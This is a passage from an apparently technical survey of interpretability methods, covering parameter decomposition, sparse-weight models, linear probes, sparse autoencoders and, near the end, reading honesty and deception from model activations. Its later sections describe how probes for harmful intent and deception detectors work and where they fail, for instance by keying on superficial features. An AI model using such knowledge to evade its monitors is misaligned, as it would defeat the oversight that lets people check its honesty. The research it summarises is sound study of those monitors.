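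The split of the input matrix also deserves little weight because any input matrix, even a random one, can be split the same way. Each of the 100 inputs has its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional stream, so we can always divide the matrix into 100 pieces that each respond to one input and ignore the rest. The pieces for absent inputs multiply zero, so ablating them changes nothing. Finding 100 pieces shows that the optimiser works, but not that training put 100 mechanisms there. The output matrix and the inserted identity matrix are more informative, because there the method had to avoid splitting by input. APD apparently failed to do so on the output matrix, and Braun and colleagues accepted the result.

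For a real language model, nobody knows the correct decomposition to compare results with. Both methods assume that a network's mechanisms add up in parameter space and that one can ablate the unused ones in any combination. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity and regard it as an empirical question, though theoretical constructions for computation in superposition approximately satisfy it, which is some reason to expect it in trained networks. The later *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs, since otherwise nobody could decompose it. A footnote adds that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

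Researchers could at least notice if this assumption failed. Gradient descent always returns some decomposition, but if the weights have no separable parts, either most inputs will need many components or the output will change when researchers ablate the supposedly inactive ones. A small change is acceptable, because inactive mechanisms in superposition still add some interference to the output. The SPD paper recommends estimating the size of this interference and accepting no larger error. Researchers therefore have to set a tolerance, and if it is too high, they could accept wrong decompositions.

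Redundancy also makes it less certain which units SPD should identify. If two subcomponents can do the same job, the network can do without one of them but not both. SPD must then give at least one a high importance, and its losses may not determine which.

Random masks are also a fairly lenient test. A network may have thousands of inactive subcomponents, and a random mask will rarely select the few combinations that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that no earlier application of SPD had measured how well the output is preserved under ablations chosen to damage it most.

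## Factoring weights directly and training models with sparse weights

Parameter decomposition has to learn its components by training and ablation. Linear algebra can split a weight matrix exactly and without data, but the parts may not match the network's mechanisms. Researchers have tried other factorisations, and some have trained new networks whose weights are easier to interpret.

### Why singular value decomposition can't separate overlapping mechanisms

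Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Part i reads direction vᵢ, writes direction uᵢ and has strength σᵢ. The reading directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions. Keeping only the k strongest parts gives the closest possible rank-k approximation of the matrix. But the number of parts, r, is the rank of the matrix, which can't exceed the smaller of its two dimensions.

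For the 2 × 3 matrix that maps three features to the three arrows in a plane, SVD therefore returns two parts instead of one per feature. The table shows what each part outputs when a feature is on.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| First SVD part | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Second SVD part | (0, 0) | (0, 0.87) | (0, −0.87) |

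The first part responds to all three features, and the second to the difference between features 2 and 3. If only feature 2 is on and we remove the second part, the activation becomes (−0.5, 0), and features 2 and 3 both read 0.25. The split also isn't unique, because both parts have strength 1.22, so any other pair of perpendicular writing directions would work equally well. Doubling the first arrow's length makes the strengths differ and the split unique, but the first part still mixes all three features.

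SVD parts can still help trace a particular prediction. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes NaNA, a method by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak. NaNA applies SVD to MLP weights and ranks the parts by how much they support a chosen next token. A few top-ranked parts can recover the model's prediction. This is weak evidence that each part is a mechanism, since the two parts in the table also recover everything the matrix does.

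### Bilinear layers

SVD factors one matrix at a time, and an MLP layer's two matrices can't be multiplied together into one because there is a nonlinear function between them. A bilinear layer avoids this problem. It multiplies its input x by two matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry, so neuron a computes (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x), where wₐ and vₐ are rows of W and V. Each output of the layer is therefore a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The weights form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional grid of numbers that gives each input pair's contribution to each output.

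Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, pick one output direction, which reduces the tensor to a symmetric matrix Q. They then split Q into its eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ:

output = xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)².

For example, a layer that computes the AND of two features outputs x₁x₂. This equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so Q has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of the same size. The two terms cancel if only one feature is on, and only the positive term remains if both are on.

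Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. In an example they chose by hand, an output feature active on words like "not" promotes positive words such as "good" when the context would otherwise favour negative ones. Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, and an approximation using only their two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. For most output features they tested, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75, but only on inputs where the feature was active. The approximation is worse at predicting when a feature stays off.

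The image results are stronger. In one test, a classifier had to detect whether an image resembled either a particular handwritten "1" or its photographic negative. Earlier researchers had worked out this rule for another network using several methods, along with the training images and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear version and recovered the rule from its weights alone, as a single dominant eigenvector. They also noticed that an unregularised digit classifier relied on pixels at the edge of the image, and used this to design a pattern that made it misclassify digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the approach, found that adding noise during training makes the eigenvectors easier to interpret.

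Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers reach the same loss as the usual alternative for equal training time, and a slightly higher loss for equal data. But researchers can't apply the method to existing models with other layers, and they need to know which output directions to study. In a shallow classifier these directions correspond to the classes, but in deeper language models Pearce and colleagues took them from SAEs, so the analysis again depended on a list of features and the data used to obtain it. The eigenvectors for one output also have to be orthogonal, which causes the same problem as in SVD if several overlapping mechanisms contribute to that output.

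### Decomposing gradients

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) allows more parts than dimensions by splitting gradients instead of weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, compare the network's output on each input with its output on another, randomly chosen input. They compute how a small change in every weight would affect the difference between the two outputs. This gives a gradient g with one entry per weight. They then learn a set of directions in parameter space, which they call subnetworks, so that a few of them can rebuild each gradient:

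g ≈ V_out Λ V_in g.

V_in turns the gradient into one number per subnetwork, Λ sets all but the largest of these to zero, and V_out converts the result back into a gradient. This is much like training an SAE on gradients.

Chrisman and colleagues split the toy model with five features in two dimensions into five subnetworks, a number they chose in advance. Each subnetwork matched one feature and was almost exactly parallel to that feature's original vector. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they attributed to interference when several features are active. Changing the weights along one subnetwork mostly affected the matching feature and slightly affected the features that overlapped it.

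Chrisman and colleagues also point out that this toy model, on which APD and SPD were tested earlier, is an easy test because each of its weights serves only one feature. They therefore built harder networks, in which subnetworks share weights, and report nearly perfect recovery there too.

The gradients L3D uses, like APD's attributions, can be zero even when removing a whole mechanism would change the output. L3D's subnetworks also don't add up to the original weights, and their signs are arbitrary. They show which directions affect an output, but not what the network would do without one of its mechanisms.

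### Sparse factors of an ordinary model

Yan and colleagues' own method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), works on existing models. It approximates a matrix as

W ≈ AB,

where most entries of A and B are zero. Column i of A and row i of B form a unit that reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. By default, SWD chooses A and B to minimise the error in the layer's output on a sample of activations, given a limit on the number of nonzero entries. The zero-data variant minimises the difference between W and AB directly.

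To extract a circuit, Yan and colleagues take a task with right and wrong answers. They estimate how much each unit contributes to the difference between the right answer's logit and the wrong answer's by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient of that difference. They keep the highest-ranked units, hold the others at their average activations, and measure how much of the difference remains. They also hold only the highest-ranked units at their averages and measure how much of the difference is lost.

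The first experiment used SWD to replace one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 Small. A replacement with half as many nonzero entries as the original, fitted on 16,384 tokens, raised the prediction loss by 0.0009. Transcoders with a similar loss used about 2 million tokens. With a quarter as many entries, the loss rose by 0.008. On four tasks, SWD's circuits needed far fewer connections than those of transcoders or a modified form of parameter decomposition. The results were similar on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but replacing one matrix in a model that large is an easy test of accuracy.

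Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder. The errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, but this training minimised next-token loss rather than distance from the original weights. Some of the resulting model's accuracy may therefore come from computations that the original model doesn't perform.

A factorization can fit the weights more closely but reproduce the model's behaviour less well. With a quarter of the entries, the zero-data variant had a relative error on the weights of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But its prediction loss was worse, because it devoted entries to directions that the model rarely uses. Its units still produced usable circuits, so researchers could in principle apply it to every checkpoint of a training run without collecting activations.

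SWD's units are only modestly sparse. The GPT-2 matrix connects 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so a unit has an average of 1,536 connections with half the entries and 768 with a quarter. An SVD part has 3,840. Yan and colleagues found that SVD circuits need more connections, but this comparison favours SWD because each SVD part counts as two and a half times as many connections as an SWD unit with half the entries.

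SWD doesn't solve the problem of the three arrows either. Its standard setting uses as many units as the smaller dimension of the matrix, which would be two here. The units don't have to be orthogonal, but two are still too few for three mechanisms. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units may also change with the starting point, the data and the number of nonzero entries, and that the circuits aren't unique. They make a good case that SWD needs little compute to produce circuits that researchers can test, but not that it finds the model's own parts.

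### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models instead of factoring existing ones in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Because each neuron then has only a few connections, it can't easily spread a concept over many dimensions.

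They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, fixing each part of the model outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task.

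The quote circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second. These components have 41 connections in total, so someone could plausibly have found the circuit by reading the weights.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. The complete model did fail this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is much better evidence than reproducing the outputs used to find the circuit. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely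 for their apparent simplicity. Even so, the bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections, too many to trace easily without a task in mind.

Gao and colleagues' ablations are also fairly lenient, since they replace supposedly irrelevant activations with a constant average. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces those activations with values from other inputs. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully pass it.

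### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a short description of when each weight matters across the training distribution.

One method sets a single MLP weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes 100 candidate rules for recognising those tokens, each as a short Python function. For one weight, the best rule checked whether the current token was "import" or "from".

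To score a rule, they remove the weight and measure the loss in two separate tests, restoring the weight only where the rule applies in one and only where it doesn't in the other. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0009, those positions recover 10%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, the other positions recover at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of all positions.

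According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description. The main results vary more, depending on how strict the test is. The strictest requires a rule to score reliably well across ten new samples of text. The table counts only nonzero weights.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
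| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models, from a 2026 post by J. Drori, give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the share of describable weights is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. Part of this gap may arise because single weights in dense models have smaller effects, which are harder to measure and describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed.

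Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. Some may have had roles that the rules couldn't express, since the rules are functions of nearby tokens only and can't easily test for meaning. For example, one weight helps keep the model from closing a string too early. Its best rule scored −0.98 when given only the current token, and 0.83 when also given the previous eight tokens. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes.

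### The price of less superposition

Sparse training reduces superposition but doesn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their more complex circuits were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models, with thousands of dimensions rather than millions, were too narrow to avoid it.

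At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. Width can therefore make up for some of the lost capability, as one would expect if concepts need dimensions of their own. Current chips process scattered zeros inefficiently, and Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Some of that gap is due to hardware and imperfect training methods, so it doesn't measure the benefit of superposition alone. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the capability of frontier models.

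Fine-tuning an existing model to have sparse weights may take far fewer training tokens than training one from scratch. Yan and colleagues' fine-tuned version of GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of their model trained from scratch, with less than 1% as many tokens. However, that count excludes GPT-2's original training, and both models kept about 32% of their weights, far more than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

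To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The training rewarded good predictions when a computation started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the signal for quote type in a four-layer sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

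These two cases show that some directions correspond across the models, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Explaining a dense model this way therefore reintroduces a learned dictionary, though its latents also have to work as parts of a sparse network.

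## Reading a chosen concept from activations

Someone monitoring a language model may only want to know whether it represents a situation as risky, or a statement as true. One way to find out is to look for a direction in the activations that tracks the chosen concept, without describing the rest of the network.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call this a top-down approach. They compare it to a school of neuroscience that explains thought by patterns of activity across many neurons instead of connections between individual ones. They also doubt that circuits can fully explain a network, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. This argument is weak, since several circuits may do the same job, but the method doesn't depend on it because it only needs the concept to have a direction in the activations.

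### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues' basic method is linear artificial tomography (LAT), which they compare to a brain scan. One of their examples is utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the person in it. They start with short scenarios that vary in utility. Using a template, they ask the model to consider the happiness in each scenario and end the prompt with "The happiness of the scenario is". Without the template, accuracy fell sharply.

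Next they choose which token's activation to read. The default is the last token, just before the model would answer, but they can also use the token for the concept itself, here "happiness". The choice matters when a prompt is misleading. When the user suggested a random answer to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at "happiness". This may be because the activation at the last token also reflects the model preparing to agree with the user. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model's concept tokens had an even larger advantage. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, one of the tokens that make up "truthfulness" was less robust than the last token.

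They then group the activations into pairs (usually 5 to 128), subtract one member of each pair from the other, and scale each difference to length one. The reading vector is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. To score a new scenario, they put it into the same template, normalise the activation at the same token and layer, and take its dot product with the reading vector.

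Zou and colleagues call LAT unsupervised because it can find the direction without labels. But a principal component doesn't show which end means "happy", so they need a few labelled examples to set the sign, and usually to choose the layer too.

To study a behavior such as honesty, the researchers give the model the same text under two instructions, one to act as an honest person and the other to act as a dishonest person. They record activations at every token of the response because the model must follow the instruction throughout.

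LAT's accuracy was 81% on utility, 93% on which of two events is likelier, 91% on which of two actions is riskier, and only 72.5% on how much power a scenario involves.

### Three ways to fit the direction

The principal component is one of several ways to get a direction from the same activations. The simplest alternative is the difference in means,

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation over examples with the concept and μ₋ the average over examples without it. LAT instead looks for the w of length one that maximises

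Σᵢ (w · δᵢ)², with δᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) / ‖hᵢ − hᵢ′‖,

where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the two activations in pair i. This formula assumes that the differences average to zero, since principal component analysis subtracts their average first. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, this step would subtract the very direction researchers want, so Zou and colleagues reverse every second one.

A logistic probe is a classifier that turns the score into a probability,

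pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · hᵢ + b)),

and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest.

If the two examples in each pair differ only in the concept, all three methods find roughly the same direction. They find different directions when the examples also vary in other ways. Suppose happiness moves the activation by 1 in one direction and text length moves it by 3 in another. With random pairs, the principal component points mostly along the length direction. Length doesn't affect the difference in means if happy and unhappy scenarios have the same average length. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of LAT runs do much worse than average because the sample happens to vary in some superficial feature.

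The probe can differ from the difference in means even with perfectly balanced examples. Suppose one coordinate of the activation holds the concept plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise, so the best direction for reading the concept is (1, −1). But the concept lies along (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) to an activation would also change a coordinate that doesn't hold the concept.

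The best direction for detecting a concept may therefore be a poor one for changing it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) takes this point from a 2014 neuroimaging paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues and applies it to SAEs, where encoder directions detect features and decoder directions represent them.

### When another concept overlaps

Superposition affects the reading even when nobody lists the features. Suppose researchers want to read a concept with unit direction f₁, and an unrelated concept has unit direction f₂. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.2. The first concept has strength 1 in every positive example and 0 in every negative one. The second has strength 1 in half of the positive examples and a fifth of the negative ones, and 0 in the rest. The difference in means is then f₁ + 0.3f₂.

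An input with f₂ at strength 5 and no f₁ scores 5 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 2.5. An input with f₁ at strength 1 scores 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.06. A detector using this direction would rank the input without the concept well above the one with it.

| Direction | Score for f₁ at strength 1 | Score for f₂ at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ + 0.3f₂ (unbalanced examples) | 1.06 | 2.5 |
| f₁ (balanced examples) | 1 | 1 |
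| f₁ − 0.2f₂ (fully corrected) | 0.96 | 0 |

Researchers can fix part of the problem by writing each text twice, with and without the concept. This makes f₂ equally common on both sides and lowers its score from 2.5 to 1. The remaining 1 comes from the overlap between the two directions, which balancing the examples can't remove.

A covariance correction can reduce the overlap too. It replaces the difference in means d with

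w = Σ⁻¹d,

where the matrix Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that vary for reasons unrelated to the label. If the variance from f₂ is nine times the background noise, f₂ at strength 5 scores only 0.25 and f₁ at strength 1 scores 0.97, up to a common scale. With less noise, the result approaches the last row of the table. A logistic probe finds the same direction if it has enough data and the activations in the two groups have normal distributions with the same covariance.

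But the correction works only for concepts that vary in the sample. If f₂ never appears, the result is f₁, and an input with f₂ at strength 5 still scores as high as one with the real concept. If f₂ appears in every positive example and no negative one, no method can separate it from the real concept using those examples. The correction also needs a lot of data, since the covariance matrix for 1,000 dimensions has about 500,000 distinct entries.

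A network with more features than dimensions also has no direction for reading one feature that is perpendicular to all the others. For the three arrows in a plane, reading along the first arrow gives −0.5 for each of the others. Reading along a direction of length one perpendicular to the second arrow gives 0.87 for the first and −0.87 for the third, so removing the interference from the second arrow increases the interference from the third.

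Real datasets contain similar imbalances. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. A logistic probe trained on this dataset responded most strongly to punctuation when run on ordinary text. Zou and colleagues' indicator for immorality responded to "use the gun" in harmless text, possibly because the phrase often accompanies immoral acts.

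### Does the model use what researchers can read?

A common objection to probes is that a direction can predict a concept even though nothing later in the network depends on it. Zou and colleagues accept this and propose four kinds of experiment. Correlation asks whether the direction predicts the concept on new inputs, including ones unlike the training examples. Manipulation adds or subtracts the direction and looks for a change in behaviour. Removal, which they call termination, tests whether the direction is necessary by deleting the activation h's component along the direction v:

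h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v.

Recovery tests whether the direction is sufficient. Researchers remove the concept completely, put back only the activity along the direction, and measure how much performance returns.

For the concept of utility, they ran all of these tests except recovery, using the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. To test manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off halfway and let the model finish each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier judged whether adding the direction gave the more positive ending.

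The logistic probe read utility most accurately, but steering with its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that worked well for both reading and steering. Removing that direction barely reduced accuracy, so the model probably represents utility in other directions too. The difference in means did best across the three experiments, and principal components also did well in all of them.

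These results answer the objection for some directions, because later layers must respond to a direction if adding it reliably changes behaviour. They don't show that the direction represents only the named concept. In the example above, adding f₁ + 0.3f₂ raises the reading along f₁ by 1.06 and the reading along f₂ by 0.5, and the change in behaviour might come from the second increase. Removing the direction has a similar side effect, deleting 21% of the reading of f₂ along with 93% of the reading of f₁.

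This makes some successful interventions hard to interpret. Zou and colleagues found a direction using only examples of racial stereotypes, and subtracting it also reduced assumptions about gender and occupation. They conclude that the model has a unified representation of bias. It may have one, but separate, overlapping directions could produce the same result.

They also checked whether directions for different concepts fit together. Risk is the expected loss from an action,

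risk = E[max(0, −U)],

where U is the utility of the outcome. They generated five plausible outcomes for each action, read the probability and utility of each from the model, and calculated the risk. After a logarithmic transformation, the result was clearly correlated with the risk they read directly, especially in earlier layers. A direction for some unrelated concept would be unlikely to pass this test, though general unpleasantness might, since it plausibly influences the readings of both utility and risk.

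### Tests against sparse autoencoders

Another way to find a direction for a chosen concept is to search an SAE's latents for one that matches. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on two layers each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents and used a language model to generate the data. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The test set included deliberately difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

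They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, they added each direction to the model's activations while it followed an instruction. Another model gave the response separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

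| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The SAE latents did badly at detection mainly because of their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. The gap between detection and steering is clearer for the logistic probe, which detected concepts as well as the difference in means but steered less than half as well.

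The high detection scores call for caution, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, and many of the concepts were about particular words or topics. A language model also wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives, so differences in style could help separate them. The low score for LAT isn't a fair test of Zou and colleagues' full method, because Wu and colleagues paired activations at random and didn't use a template to ask about the concept.

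All the steering directions did worse than prompting the model to include the concept. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, came closest. It trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce text containing it. Steering with a single direction can therefore work fairly well, but the direction has to be trained for steering.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs only as detectors, but on 113 datasets and against stronger competing methods. They expected SAEs to help most when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe using a few meaningful latents should overfit less than one using thousands of raw activation values. They used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset, then repeated the choice with SAE probes included. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and average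 performance fell slightly. Including SAE probes didn't help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation scores are unreliable with mislabelled data, so there they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse.

They also found a latent that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on text translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A researcher who chose this latent to represent the concept of a living room would have chosen something narrower than that concept.

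SAE probes did better when the researchers combined information from all the tokens in a text. They beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%, but the figure dropped to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. Even a win for SAE probes might not have shown much about the latents, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs with frozen parts did as well as fully trained ones on probing tests.

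### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result on a task more directly relevant to safety, recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they generalised clearly worse than the linear probes. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

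A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also generalised worse than one trained on the activations themselves, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about the concept. A poor choice of latents can't explain this result, because the probe could use everything in the reconstruction.

However, the probe's success doesn't show that the model has a single feature for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues note that the probe may combine many concepts, none of which is harmful intent itself. Such a combination would be good enough for a detector as long as it keeps working on new inputs, but it would be less useful for explaining the model.

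Partly because of these results, the team announced in 2025 that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority for now. It planned to study differences between models, models built to show deception, and models that reason before answering. Smith and colleagues don't think SAEs are useless, since SAEs helped them find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But they doubt that SAEs or related methods, including transcoders, will transform interpretability soon, if ever.

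### Better labels for latents

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimated how well SAEs can steer. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were often active in posts with a given tag but rarely in others, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately.

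On several of the sites, these latents steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, did in *AxBench*, where it scored around 0.6. Prompting still did better. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, the result shows that SAEs contain some latents that steer well, but not that they contain one for any concept a researcher needs. The tags were also simpler than the *AxBench* descriptions, and prompting improved with them too.

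Jørgensen and Hansen's selection included a score meant to predict each latent's effect on the model's output. Leaving it out made little difference, so for these latents a good match with the topic was usually enough to predict that steering would work. This is consistent with the poor steering of logistic probes, because their method detected each topic with the latent's encoder but steered along its decoder direction, which was trained to reconstruct activations.

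## What readings of honesty have shown

Honesty is an obvious concept to read from activations, because a model that is lying may also lie when asked about it. But studies of honesty have measured several different things. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it believes. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" is false but honest, while "Canberra", given to mislead the user, is true but dishonest.

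Researchers have to infer what a model believes, although they can look up whether a statement is true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour. The paper also distinguishes strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, from merely saying something one believes to be false, as an actor does on stage.

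### Searching for knowledge without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to extract knowledge from a model without supplying the right answers, since people won't always know them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They record the model's activation for each version, then subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the words themselves no longer separate the two groups. A linear probe turns the results into two probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is true and p⁻ that "No" is true. Training minimises the average of

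(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25 per question, compared with 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one.

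CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a logistic probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of these averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets.

These scores measure truth, because they compare the probe's answers with the correct ones. Burns and colleagues came closer to measuring belief in one experiment, where they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate, scoring 83.8% with the misleading questions and 82.1% without them. The model apparently still represented answers that it had stopped giving. The misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so those models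 couldn't provide the same evidence.

### Why consistency doesn't identify knowledge

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

To see why, sort the questions into two groups by some irrelevant property, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. For every question, one of these values is 1 and the other is 0. They add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

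A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result. After correcting a bias towards low probabilities in the original loss, they showed that any trained probe can be changed to give any other set of answers at the same loss. The change replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe disagrees with those answers. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum was 0.1 above 1 and is now 0.1 below it, so the consistency term doesn't change. With the correction, the confidence term doesn't change either.

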